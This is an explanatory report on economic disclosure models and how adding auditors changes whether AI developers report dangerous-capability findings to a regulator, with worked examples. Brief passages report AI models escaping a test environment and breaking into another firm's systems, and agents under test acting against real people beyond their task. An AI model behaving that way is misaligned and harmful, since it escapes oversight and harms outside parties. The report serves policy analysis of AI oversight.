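# Do additional AI developers or auditors reduce each other's disclosure of safety findings to a regulator?

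## What do AI developers and auditors report to regulators, and what can they leave out?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help somebody do serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. A regulator (any public body that decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and on what terms) learns most of what it knows about these tests from the developer that trained the model and from outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous third-party evaluation of a developer's systems and practices, together with checks on the developer's safety claims, all with deep access to non-public information. Both developers and auditors can withhold results. Economists have worked out conditions under which adding more developers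 or auditors leads each of them to disclose less to the regulator.

A dangerous capability evaluation gives a model a harmful task under controlled conditions and records how far the model gets. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built one called The Last Ones, in which the model attacks a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the same attack would take a human about 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. In December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest test of this kind that AISI has built. AISI is a state body, but here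 it is closer to an auditor than to a regulator, because it can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over.

A developer has plenty of discretion in how to report a result like six out of ten. AISI explains that its ranges simulate small, undefended networks and that the model starts with a foothold already inside, so the figure is a poor guide to what would happen at a well-guarded bank. The result also depends on which version of the model was tested. A developer who had privately tested both versions could report the 3 and omit the 6 without writing anything false.

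Reports vary greatly in detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what a company might share about its internal tests into levels. At the minimal level, the company makes assertions about its evaluation runs, including conflicting results. A more substantial disclosure adds the method, sample size and confidence intervals. Only a comprehensive disclosure gives outsiders the full reports and the transcripts of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the model misbehave).

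Auditors, too, may publish less than they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines audits in which the evaluators work inside the developer's offices. It describes four possible outcomes: no publication, a bare statement that the audit took place, a summary, or a detailed report. An exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings, can reduce a planned report to the bare statement. In the summer of 2026, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in which the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Their public report sets out evidence and methods at length, but the terms allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. Charnock and colleagues also warn that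 developers who commission audits case by case may be more willing to do so when they expect good results.

A regulator may see more than the public does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that California and New York require confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of AI. But developers write these reports themselves, and their own promises don't settle what the reports must include. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, and found phrases like "as appropriate" attached to significant actions. Such loose wording makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

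### Evidence that a source can withhold but not fake

In this report, a *finding* is verifiable evidence from an evaluation. A *source* is anyone who may hold a finding and who decides whether to report it. The source can report the finding truthfully or withhold it, but cannot fake it.

The assumption that reports are truthful rests on the consequences of lying, not on anyone's good character. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a diamond seller, who can guarantee a stone's weight in writing because any neutral party with a scale can check it later. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, pointed to product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, defended the assumption by arguing that evidence is verifiable and that a source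 faces a large penalty if a report turns out to be untrue. The assumption fits a score on The Last Ones reasonably well, because someone else with access to the same model can run the test again.

The assumption that findings cannot be faked is best treated as an approximation. It holds better for a model's score than for the claim that the score describes the product on sale. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not verify, from public documents and ordinary access, that the evaluated model was the one the company was serving to customers. A true finding about one model can therefore be mistaken for a finding about another. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* says that reports on internal use may also be hard to verify, but that developers have only weak incentives to mislead.

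A regulator can check a false number more easily than a developer's or auditor's silence. If an evaluation ran properly and the model failed every attempt, that is a reassuring finding. But a developer or auditor may have no finding because the test broke down or never took place, and it cannot prove that it has none.

When an auditor reports nothing, a regulator cannot tell from the silence whether the auditor has no findings or is withholding them. In August 2026, AISI reported an incident in which AI agents under test had taken action against real people, well outside their task, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. It was able to resume most of the work only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,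 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. An official who heard nothing from an auditor in those weeks could have attributed the silence to the pause or the lack of access, even if the auditor was withholding an alarming result.

### Why silence should give a source away, and why it often does not

Grossman and Milgrom both showed that hiding a test result fails completely when reporting is free and the regulator knows the developer has run the test.

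In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that can hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and is allowed to say nothing, but not to lie. A sensible buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more.

The same reasoning works with three grades of safety finding. A person's *belief in safety* is the probability they give to the model being safe. Suppose a good finding would bring the regulator's belief to 0.9, a middling one to 0.4 and a bad one to 0.2. The three are equally likely, so the regulator starts at their average, 0.5. The developer knows which finding it holds and wants the regulator's belief to be as high as possible.

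1. If developers stayed silent whatever they had found, the regulator would stay at 0.5. A developer with a good finding can do much better by reporting it, and get 0.9. So it reports.
2. The regulator can work this out. Silence now means a middling or a bad finding, and the belief after silence drops to the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3. A developer with a middling finding is better off at 0.4, so it reports too.
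3. Only the bad finding is left. The regulator treats silence as 0.2, exactly what the bad report would have produced, and the developer gains nothing by withholding it.

Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom called the listener's attitude "extreme skepticism". He listed a regulated firm facing its regulator among the situations such a model can describe. If the argument held in practice, a regulator with this attitude would need a ban on lying but no rule requiring companies to disclose what they know.

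However, this depends on both assumptions. Milgrom's seller could in effect prove "I have reported everything I know", and Milgrom left others to explore the case where nobody can prove this. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One answer, which later work has adopted, is that the audience cannot be sure the manager has any information.

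Put that into the example. Half the time the developer has no finding; the other half, it holds one of the three, with a chance of one in six each. Suppose that it reports only the good one. Silence then comes from a developer with nothing (chance 1/2, belief 0.5), with a middling finding (1/6, belief 0.4) or with a bad one (1/6, belief 0.2). The regulator's *silence belief*, its belief in safety after a source reports nothing, is the weighted average:

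(1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 0.42

A developer with a middling finding gets 0.4 if it discloses the finding and 0.42 if it does not, so it stays silent, as does the developer with the bad finding. The regulator cannot solve this by being more suspicious of silence, because its suspicion must allow for the silent developers that really do have no finding. The *disclosure threshold*, the least favourable finding that the source still reports, has risen from the bottom grade to the top.

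The other failure can occur even when the regulator knows that every developer has a finding. Suppose reporting is as bad for the developer as a 0.25 drop in the regulator's belief. A developer with a good finding still reports it, because 0.9 minus 0.25 leaves 0.65, compared with 0.3 for silence. A developer with a middling finding would end up with only 0.15 by reporting it. Silence leaves it with 0.3, and would leave it with 0.2 even if the regulator assumed the worst. It therefore withholds the finding, as does a developer with a bad one. Kartik and colleagues trace this point to Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and to work by Robert Verrecchia in 1983. Jovanovic also concluded that free markets produce more disclosure than is good for society, but warned that this conclusion seemed to depend on special features of the model, including the assumption that nobody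 can misrepresent anything.

### What it costs to report, and what it costs to hide

The 0.25 in the example is a *disclosure cost*, the net cost of reporting a finding regardless of what the regulator then concludes. It excludes any harm the developer expects from the regulator thinking worse of the model, because the regulator's belief already accounts for that harm. A disclosure cost therefore applies equally to reassuring and alarming reports. In a typical case described by Charnock and colleagues, a company's lawyers and other staff may have to identify the relevant internal records, redact them and review them for personal data before the company shares them with evaluators.

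A developer or auditor may also face a *concealment cost*, which is a net cost of withholding a finding it holds, such as an expected penalty. SB 53, California's law on the largest AI developers, specifies fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer would risk such a fine if it withheld a result it had promised in its framework to report. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the US road safety agency fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years.

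Most sources face costs from both reporting and hiding a finding, and the difference between the two matters for their choice. In an invented example, preparing a report costs a developer $200,000, while hiding the finding carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, which is an expected $100,000. Reporting therefore costs $100,000 more than hiding. If the chance of getting caught were one in two, the expected fine would be $500,000, and hiding would cost $300,000 more than reporting. Kartik and colleagues write the net cost of reporting as *c*. The source faces a disclosure cost when *c* is above zero and a concealment cost when it is below zero.

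### Which findings go missing

A developer wants the regulator to think its model is safe, so a failed attack on The Last Ones is a favourable finding and a completed one is unfavourable. If the developer leaves anything out, it will be evidence that the model is dangerous.

Some sources want the reverse. A rival that has tested a competitor's model might want it held back, and would report the completed attack but leave out the failed ones. The regulator then misses reassuring evidence, and if it makes a mistake, it will probably be to block a model that was fine. Two sources have *same interests* if they want to move the regulator's belief in the same direction, and *opposed interests* if they want to move it in opposite directions.

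Auditors' incentives vary. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who depend on the developer for future work may soften their findings. Such evaluators would share the developer's interests, though less strongly. A public institute that expects more blame for a disaster than for a delay could easily have the opposite bias.

A regulator that suspects findings are going missing can ask another source, but this can lead its existing sources to report either more or less. Economists have mostly favored adding sources. A January 2026 paper by Kartik and colleagues lists several formal models, starting with one by Milgrom and John Roberts in 1986, in which competition between sources helps the decision-maker, but its own answer is conditional. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) had already sketched the result: under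 certain assumptions, an added source leads the others to report less when reporting carries the net cost, and more when hiding does. So before a regulator adds an auditor, it needs to know which cost is greater for its existing sources.

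## When does a single developer report a finding?

Even with a single developer, it matters whether reporting or hiding a finding is the greater burden. Kartik, Lee and Suen therefore begin with one developer and one regulator. In their model, the developer may stay silent because it has no finding or because reporting would be a burden.

In their theory, the AI model is either safe or unsafe. At the start, the developer and the regulator agree on the probability that it is safe, called the *prior* and written π. The developer then obtains a finding with probability p, which is the same whether the AI model is safe or unsafe. If the developer has no finding, it cannot prove that.

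Kartik and colleagues label each finding with the belief in safety that it justifies. A finding of 0.8 leaves anyone who sees it 80 percent sure that the AI model is safe. So when the developer reports a finding s, the regulator's belief becomes s.

The developer's payoff is the regulator's final belief, less c if it reports, so c is on the same scale as beliefs. For the invented developer, reporting cost $100,000 more than hiding. If it would pay $1 million to move the regulator from certain that the AI model is unsafe to certain that it is safe, then c is 0.1. If a penalty makes hiding cost more than reporting, c is negative and raises the payoff from reporting. This has the same effect on the decision as lowering the payoff from hiding by the same amount.

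As a simplification, the developer's payoff rises linearly with the regulator's belief. If the regulator instead released every AI model above some fixed level of belief, a developer would care only about reaching that level. A linear payoff fits better if the developer doesn't know how much reassurance the regulator will want, or if more reassurance brings lighter conditions.

### The regulator's belief after silence

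Suppose the regulator thinks that the developer reports every finding at or above a threshold t and withholds the rest. As before, the silence belief is a weighted average, here of the prior (for developers with no finding) and the average withheld finding. Write F(t) for the share of findings that fall below t, and m(t) for their average. Then

silence belief = [(1 − p) × π + p × F(t) × m(t)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × F(t)]

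The example that follows is a fresh calculation from this formula, not a result from the paper. Let the prior be 1/2, let the developer have a finding half the time, and let every finding between 0 and 1 be equally likely. Then F(t) is t and m(t) is t/2, and the formula simplifies to

silence belief = (1 + t²) ÷ (2(1 + t))

At a threshold of 0, the developer reports every finding, so it is silent only when it has none, and the regulator's belief after silence stays at 0.5. That belief falls to 0.433 at a threshold of 0.2, reaches a minimum of 0.414, and then rises to 0.438 at a threshold of 0.7. At a threshold of 1 it is back at 0.5, because the silence of a developer that never reports carries no information.

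The curve turns because raising the threshold adds findings to the silent group, which can lower or raise the group's average. Raising it slightly from 0.2 adds findings of about 0.2, which are below the group's average of 0.433, so the average falls. Raising it slightly from 0.7 adds findings of about 0.7, which are above the group's average, so the average rises. The turning point is where the threshold equals the silence belief.

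### Where the developer draws the line

If the developer reports a finding s, it gets s − c. If it stays silent, it gets the silence belief, however good or bad the finding is. Reporting therefore becomes more attractive as findings improve, and the developer does follow a threshold rule. At the threshold itself, it must be indifferent:

t − c = silence belief

A threshold that satisfies this equation is an *equilibrium*: the regulator has guessed the threshold correctly, and the developer has no reason to change it. Putting the example's silence belief into the equation gives t² + 2(1 − c)t − (1 + 2c) = 0, and the positive solution is

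t = c − 1 + √(2 + c²)

An equation in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) provides a check on this. It covers a source that may be uninformed and also faces a fixed cost to report. With the example's numbers, it reduces to the same quadratic.

The table gives the solution with a disclosure cost, with no cost and with a concealment cost. Its last column gives the solutions for a developer that has a finding three quarters of the time.

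| Net cost of reporting, c | Threshold (p = 1/2) | Silence belief (p = 1/2) | Threshold (p = 3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (disclosure cost) | 0.518 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| 0 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.333 |
| −0.1 (concealment cost) | 0.318 | 0.418 | 0.241 |

Because findings are spread evenly, the threshold is also the share of findings that the developer withholds. When p = 1/2, the developer withholds about 52 percent of its findings under the disclosure cost and about 32 percent under the concealment cost. The threshold reaches 1 at c = 0.5, where the developer reports nothing, and 0 at c = −0.5, where it reports everything.

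### The gap between the developer and the regulator

In the example, the regulator ends up at 0.418 after silence under either kind of cost, and the match is exact because the findings are evenly spread. But the developer at the threshold is in a very different position in the two cases.

Under the disclosure cost, the developer at the threshold holds a finding of 0.518. It thinks its AI model is safer than a regulator that receives no report does. Correcting the regulator's belief by reporting is worth 0.1 to the developer, but the disclosure cost is also 0.1. Under the concealment cost, the developer at the threshold holds a finding of 0.318. A regulator that receives no report then rates the model 0.1 higher than the developer does, and the concealment cost of 0.1 cancels that advantage.

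In general, the indifference equation implies that threshold minus silence belief equals c whenever the threshold lies strictly between the worst and best possible findings. Kartik and colleagues call this difference *disagreement*. The two parties can disagree despite starting with the same prior because the developer knows the regulator's belief, but the regulator does not know the developer's. A well-known theorem by Robert Aumann (1976) rules out such disagreement when each knows what the other believes. The direction of the disagreement also determines how the developer responds to a second source.

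A rival that wants the AI model held back reports low safety findings and withholds high ones. With the same numbers and a disclosure cost of 0.1, it reports findings up to 0.482, and if it stays silent, the regulator's safety estimate is 0.582. At its threshold, the rival therefore thinks the AI model is less safe than the regulator does. With a disclosure cost, a developer or rival at its threshold would gain from correcting the regulator's estimate, but by no more than the cost of disclosing. With a concealment cost, silence at the threshold leaves the regulator with an estimate more favorable to the source than the finding itself would.

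The gap also limits what a regulator can achieve by lowering the disclosure cost. If it removes a disclosure cost of 0.1, the developer starts to report findings between 0.414 and 0.518 but still withholds everything below 0.414. The newly reported findings are close to the prior, so the regulator learns little from them about whether the AI model is safe. For a given p, only a concealment cost lowers the threshold further, because only then will the developer report a finding worse than the silence belief. Worse findings require a higher concealment cost, which in this example is about 0.43 for a finding of 0.05.

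### What makes the developer report more

Kartik and colleagues prove that a developer reports more when it is more likely to have a finding. The regulator then has better reason to suspect a silent developer of hiding something, so the silence belief falls at any given threshold. In the example, raising the probability of a finding, p, from 1/2 to 3/4 lowers the threshold by 0.08 with no cost and by between 0.07 and 0.08 in the two cases with a cost. As p approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero if reporting is free or hiding is costly, which is the unraveling of Grossman and Milgrom. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, it falls no lower than 0.2. Requiring every developer to run a certain test could therefore bring out more findings even without a requirement to report them, provided the regulator knew that developers ran the test.

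Lower disclosure costs and higher concealment costs also lead to more reporting. The effect of higher stakes depends on which kind of cost the developer faces. Suppose a favourable decision becomes twice as valuable to the developer while the dollar costs stay the same. The cost c, measured against beliefs, then halves. A disclosure cost of 0.1 becomes 0.05, and the threshold falls from 0.518 to 0.465, so the developer reports more. A concealment cost of 0.1 also becomes 0.05, but the threshold rises from 0.318 to 0.365, so the developer reports less. A fine fixed in dollars therefore leads the developer to report less bad news as the AI model becomes more valuable.

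More precise tests have a similar effect to a higher p. They lead a developer to report more if hiding findings carries the net cost. When reporting carries the net cost, Kartik and colleagues need a further condition for the same result, on how the added precision spreads out the findings.

All this assumes a fixed penalty. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) examines a seller who must pay the buyer damages, proportional to the overpayment, if an investigation reveals that the seller hid an estimate of the asset's value. Over a wide range of cases, raising the damages makes the seller disclose less often. The published version, *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2017), reports the same effect from a higher chance of getting caught.

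This happens because a seller at the threshold has hardly misled the buyer, so its expected damages are close to zero and the penalty gives it no incentive to disclose. Silence also becomes more rewarding, because buyers will pay more for a silent seller's asset if they may collect damages later.

A regulator that fines a developer does not pay more for silence, so this last effect should be absent, but the weakness at the threshold remains. Suppose that reporting is free and the expected fine is half of what the developer gains in the regulator's belief by hiding a finding. A developer with a finding of 0.3 gains 0.114 from silence and expects to lose 0.057, so it hides the finding. As long as the expected fine is less than the gain, the threshold stays at 0.414. To move the threshold, the expected fine must exceed the gain even when the withheld finding is only slightly worse than the regulator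 had assumed.

The regulator may also not know how large the developer's costs are. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, each source knows its own cost, but the audience knows only the range of possible costs. Each source's threshold is therefore the silence belief plus its own c. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted this version to company managers' earnings forecasts and estimated that costs were high on average and varied widely. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which managers would have withheld if they all faced the same disclosure cost. A regulator should likewise expect some developers to report alarming findings while others withhold mildly reassuring ones.

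### When several outcomes are possible

Kartik and colleagues show that there is exactly one equilibrium with no cost or a concealment cost. With a disclosure cost, there can be several. The evenly spread findings don't show this, but the earlier example with good, middling and bad findings (0.9, 0.4 and 0.2) does. Suppose the regulator knows that the developer has one of these three findings, and reporting costs 0.15.

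A developer with a middling finding may report it or stay silent, depending on which the regulator expects, and either expectation proves correct. If the regulator expects a report, it infers a bad finding from silence, and the silence belief is 0.2. The developer gets 0.25 by reporting, so it reports. If the regulator expects the developer to stay silent, the silence belief is 0.3. Reporting still yields 0.25, so the developer stays silent.

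In a third equilibrium, between the other two, one in three developers with a middling finding withhold it. The silence belief is then 0.25, which makes them indifferent between reporting and withholding. If the cost rises to 0.16, they are indifferent at a silence belief of 0.24, which requires that only one in four withhold, so a higher cost leads to more reporting in this equilibrium. The equilibrium is unstable because if slightly more developers withheld, the silence belief would rise and the rest would want to withhold too.

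Bertomeu and colleagues constructed a similar case with a continuous range of values. A third of firms come from a group with a median value of about 2.7, the others from a group with a median of about 7.4, and disclosure costs 3. This case has three equilibria, and in the middle one a higher cost also leads to more disclosure. They also showed that if the distribution of values is log-concave, which rules out two separate peaks, there is only one equilibrium with partial disclosure. The distribution of safety findings might well not be log-concave if AI models fell into a clearly safe group and a clearly dangerous one.

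Kartik and colleagues handle the multiple equilibria by tracking those with the highest and lowest thresholds, where lower disclosure costs lead to more disclosure. The regulator is best off with the lowest threshold, but the developer, before it knows its finding, prefers the highest. The regulator's average belief equals the prior at any threshold, so the developer gains from a higher one only by incurring the disclosure cost less often. Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the outcome with the least disclosure is the most plausible, because a silent source could propose a more favorable interpretation of its silence, and every source that gained from this interpretation would also stay silent, making it correct.

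The other important assumption is that the regulator reads a report exactly as the developer meant it. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), investors read a firm's report with some error. This benefits a firm at the reporting threshold, because investors know that every reporting firm is at least that good and partly mistake it for a better one. If the disclosure cost is low enough, every firm reports. At higher costs there are two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, raising the cost increases disclosure further. Almost every firm reports in that equilibrium, so investors infer that a silent firm is among the very worst, and firms will accept a high disclosure cost to avoid that inference.

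A regulator working through hundreds of pages of red-teaming transcripts could easily misjudge a finding in this way. However, the main version of the theory sets no lower limit on a firm's value, whereas a regulator's belief that a system is safe cannot fall below zero. With such a limit, the reversal holds only over a middle range of costs, because the damage from silence is limited too.

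## How does a second source change the first one's choice?

Suppose an auditor has also tested the developer's AI model. The developer and the auditor decide at the same time whether to report, and neither knows what the other has found. Kartik and colleagues assume that the two hold *independent findings*, meaning that, given the truth about the model, the errors in one finding are unrelated to the errors in the other. So if the model is safe but the developer's test made it look dangerous, the auditor's test is no more likely than usual to be wrong in the same way.

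Independence allows the regulator to update on the developer's report or silence as though there were no auditor, and then update the resulting belief using the auditor's message.

If the developer reports a finding of 0.6, the developer and the regulator both hold a belief of 0.6. The auditor may then raise or lower the regulator's belief, but because the developer shares that belief, it expects the belief to stay at 0.6 on average, however much the auditor reports. So a second source can change what the developer expects to gain from silence, but not what it expects to gain from reporting. If the developer stays silent, it and the regulator usually disagree, and the developer must predict how the auditor's message will affect a belief it considers mistaken.

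### Information validates the prior

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved a theorem about how people expect evidence to change each other's opinions. If two people disagree about how likely something is, know each other's opinions, and agree on how reliable some forthcoming evidence will be, each expects the evidence to move the other, on average, towards his or her own current opinion. Each also expects better evidence to move the other further.

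For example, a developer believes with probability 0.8 that its AI model is safe, and a regulator believes it with probability 0.4. Somebody is about to run a test that safe models pass 75% of the time and unsafe ones 25% of the time. A pass would raise the regulator's belief to 0.667, and a failure would lower it to 0.182. The regulator gives a pass a probability of 0.45, so it expects its belief to stay at 0.4 on average. The developer thinks the model is probably safe, so it gives a pass a probability of 0.65 and expects the regulator's belief to rise to 0.497 on average. If the test were right 90% of the time instead of 75%, the developer would expect that average to be 0.652.

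The two extremes show why the result holds. If the test is useless, the developer expects the regulator's belief to stay at 0.4. If the test reveals the truth, the regulator's belief moves to 1 or 0. The developer gives the first outcome a probability of 0.8, so it expects an average of 0.8. Any real test falls between these extremes, so the developer expects it to move the regulator's belief part of the way from 0.4 towards 0.8.

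A 2019 version of Kartik and colleagues' paper gives a short proof of the theorem for two possible truths, here "safe" and "unsafe". Any test result has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it comes from a safe model than from an unsafe one. Both people multiply their starting odds by this ratio, so one person's final belief is a fixed function of the other's. The function curves upwards or downwards depending on who started out more optimistic. The proof then uses the statistician David Blackwell's result that better evidence raises the average of any upward-curving function of beliefs and lowers the average of any downward-curving one. The theorem needs extra conditions on how the beliefs and the evidence are ordered only when there are more than two possible truths.

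The theorem is about averages, so a particular result can still move two people's beliefs further apart. If one person starts at 0.5 and the other at 0.1, and a test that is right 80 percent of the time comes out favourably, they move to 0.80 and 0.31, and the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.49. Neither of them can expect the gap to grow before seeing the result. Real people seem to reason roughly this way, although Agranov and Detkova (2026) found in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs* that people's expectations of how others will update respond too weakly to the quality of the evidence.

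### How far the threshold moves

Kartik and colleagues prove the direction of the effect on disclosure but give no formula for its size. A formula follows from their assumptions in a few lines of algebra.

Let η be the silence belief, which here is the regulator's belief after the developer stays silent but before the auditor's message. Let s be the developer's own belief, given its finding. Let H be the regulator's average final belief if the AI model is safe, and L the average if it is unsafe.

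1. The regulator cannot expect its own belief to move in a particular direction, so ηH + (1 − η)L = η.
2. The developer gives the safe case a probability of s rather than η, so it expects the regulator to end at sH + (1 − s)L.
3. Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves (s − η)(H − L). With D = H − L, the developer therefore expects the regulator to end at

η + (s − η)D

D is the share of the regulator's remaining uncertainty that the auditor's message removes on average, from 0 for a useless message to 1 for a fully revealing one. It equals the variance of the regulator's final belief, as the regulator would calculate it, divided by η(1 − η), which is the variance if the message revealed the truth. (The two definitions agree because, for anyone who updates correctly, the covariance of the final belief with the truth equals the variance of the final belief.) In the example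 with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4, D is 0.24 for the weaker test and 0.63 for the stronger one.

A developer at its threshold t must be indifferent between reporting, which yields t − c, and silence, which now yields η + (t − η)D. Rearranging gives

t − η = c ÷ (1 − D)

For a lone developer, the right-hand side was c. With an auditor present, the developer behaves as a lone developer would if its cost had grown from c to c/(1 − D). This holds for both kinds of cost.

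With a disclosure cost, the threshold rises as the auditor's message becomes more informative, so the developer reports less when the auditor reports more. Economists call such choices *strategic substitutes*. With a concealment cost, c is negative and magnifying it lowers the threshold, so the developer reports more when the auditor reports more. The choices are then *strategic complements*. With no net cost, there is nothing to magnify, and the developer uses the same threshold as it would alone. In Proposition 3, Kartik and colleagues prove these three results for any distribution of findings.

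The table shows the developer's threshold in the previous section's example, where the prior is 1/2, findings are evenly spread, and each source has a finding half the time and faces the same cost. The thresholds come from solving the equation above for both sources together, because D depends on how much the other source reports. In the last column, the second source is instead an auditor that always has a finding and always reports it.

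| Net cost of reporting, c | Developer alone | Second source, same interests | Second source, opposed interests | Auditor that always reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (disclosure cost) | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.571 |
| 0 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| −0.1 (concealment cost) | 0.318 | 0.306 | 0.308 | 0.273 |

These effects are small. Under the disclosure cost, a second source with the same interests leads the developer to withhold about 53 percent of its findings instead of 52. Raising the developer's own chance of having a finding from 1/2 to 3/4 moved the threshold about six times as much. The second source has so little effect because D is only about 0.11 when the interests are the same and 0.09 when they are opposed. The second source often has no finding, withholds about half of those it does have, and seldom resolves the question even when it reports one. With an auditor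 that always reports, D is 0.33 and the shift is about four times as large as with the second source.

The effect can also be large, though. If the auditor's message removed 80 percent of the regulator's uncertainty, the multiplier would be five, and a disclosure or concealment cost of 0.1 would act like one of 0.5. At that level, the developer in this example reports nothing if the cost is for disclosure and everything if it is for concealment.

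A second source can affect the developer's choice even if it makes no choice of its own. Kartik and colleagues point out that their analysis also applies to information the regulator gets from anywhere else, so a test the regulator runs itself would affect the developer in the same way as an equally informative auditor.

When both sources choose what to report, each one's response affects the other's. Suppose a regulator pays for better equipment so that the auditor has a finding more often. In Proposition 4, Kartik and colleagues show that under a concealment cost, both sources' thresholds for reporting fall. The auditor reports more, which leads the developer to report more, which encourages the auditor further. Under a disclosure cost, the auditor still reports more, but the developer reports less. Covering part of only the auditor's disclosure cost would also make the auditor report more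 and the developer report less.

The effect of lowering a disclosure cost for both sources at once is harder to predict. Each source has a direct reason to report more, but its partner also becomes more forthcoming, which is a reason to report less. Kartik and colleagues show that either effect can be larger. In the evenly spread example, the direct effect is much larger, and removing the cost lowers both thresholds from 0.531 to 0.414.

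### Why this is not free-riding

Free-riding, in which the developer lets the auditor bear the expense of reassuring the regulator, doesn't seem to explain the disclosure-cost result, because it requires both sources to want the same thing. The table shows nearly the same effect when the second source is a rival that wants the AI model held back, and a developer can hardly rely on a rival that reports only alarming findings to reassure the regulator.

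A developer that stays silent counts on the rival's evidence to correct the regulator's belief, which the developer knows is too low. With the rival present and a disclosure cost of 0.1, a developer at its threshold holds a finding of about 0.53, while its silence would leave the regulator's belief at 0.42. If the rival reports an alarming finding, that belief falls to about 0.19 on average, but the developer puts the chance of this at only 23 percent. If the rival stays silent too, the belief rises to 0.5, because silence from a source that would have liked to report bad news is mildly good news. Averaged over both outcomes, the developer expects the regulator's belief to end at about 0.43. Silence becomes slightly more attractive because the developer gets this small improvement over 0.42 without incurring the disclosure cost.

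The rival reasons the same way, but in the opposite direction. At its own threshold, it thinks the AI model is less safe than the regulator does, so it expects further evidence to lower the regulator's estimate of safety. It therefore reports findings only up to 0.471, instead of the 0.482 it would choose alone. Two opponents can thus each report less, because each expects further evidence to move the regulator somewhat toward its own, different view.

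Under a concealment cost, a second source makes the first one report more. A developer that hides a finding of 0.31 to avoid its consequences leaves the regulator's estimate at 0.42, which the developer believes is too optimistic. Further evidence will probably undo some of this advantage, but the developer still bears the full concealment cost. Hiding therefore becomes less worthwhile, and the threshold falls. This result does not fit a related explanation, that a second source makes the first one's report less likely to matter, because that would predict less reporting under a concealment cost too.

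### Reports in turn, hidden interests and larger groups

In practice, an auditor may read the developer's report before deciding what to disclose. The same result still holds for the source that goes first. Kartik and colleagues show in Proposition 5 that a better-informed second source leads the first to report less under a disclosure cost and more under a concealment cost. With no cost, the first source again behaves as if it were alone.

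The source that goes second faces the same choice as a lone source, except that the first report has changed the regulator's starting belief. If disclosure has a cost, this change can be enough to keep the second source silent. In the running example, suppose the developer has already reported a finding of 0.95. Even the best possible finding from an auditor with the same interests would then raise the regulator's belief by less than 0.07 compared with silence. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the auditor stays silent whatever it has found, even if the finding is reassuring.

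In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) found a similar pattern in a model and a laboratory experiment. Sources disclosed less as a public signal became more favourable. But the mechanism is different, because their public signal is correlated with what the source knows, and part of their audience does not infer bad news from silence.

The regulator may also not know whether an auditor wants the AI model released or blocked. If it thinks the two types are equally likely and the example's other numbers stay the same, silence leaves the regulator's belief at 0.5, by symmetry. With a disclosure cost of 0.1 and no other source, an auditor that wants the model released reports findings of at least 0.6, and one that wants it blocked reports findings of at most 0.4, so neither reports findings between 0.4 and 0.6. With a concealment cost of 0.1 instead, the ranges overlap, and both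 types report findings between 0.4 and 0.6.

A second source affects both types in the same way. Under the disclosure cost, each type expects the new evidence to correct the regulator in its favour, so both report less, even though they expect corrections in opposite directions. The range of findings that neither type reports widens from 2c to 2c/(1 − D). Under a concealment cost, each type expects an unfavourable correction and reports more.

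Kartik and colleagues extend the main result to any number of sources with independent findings. For each source, D then measures the combined value of all the other sources' messages. Under a concealment cost, adding a source leads all the others to report more. Under a disclosure cost, any two sources' reports are still substitutes, but adding a source may lead a particular existing source to report more or less. Suppose a government institute joins a developer and an auditor. The institute's reports give the developer a reason to report less. They also lead the auditor to report less, which gives the developer a reason to report more. If the auditor cuts back sharply, the developer could end up reporting more than before the institute joined.

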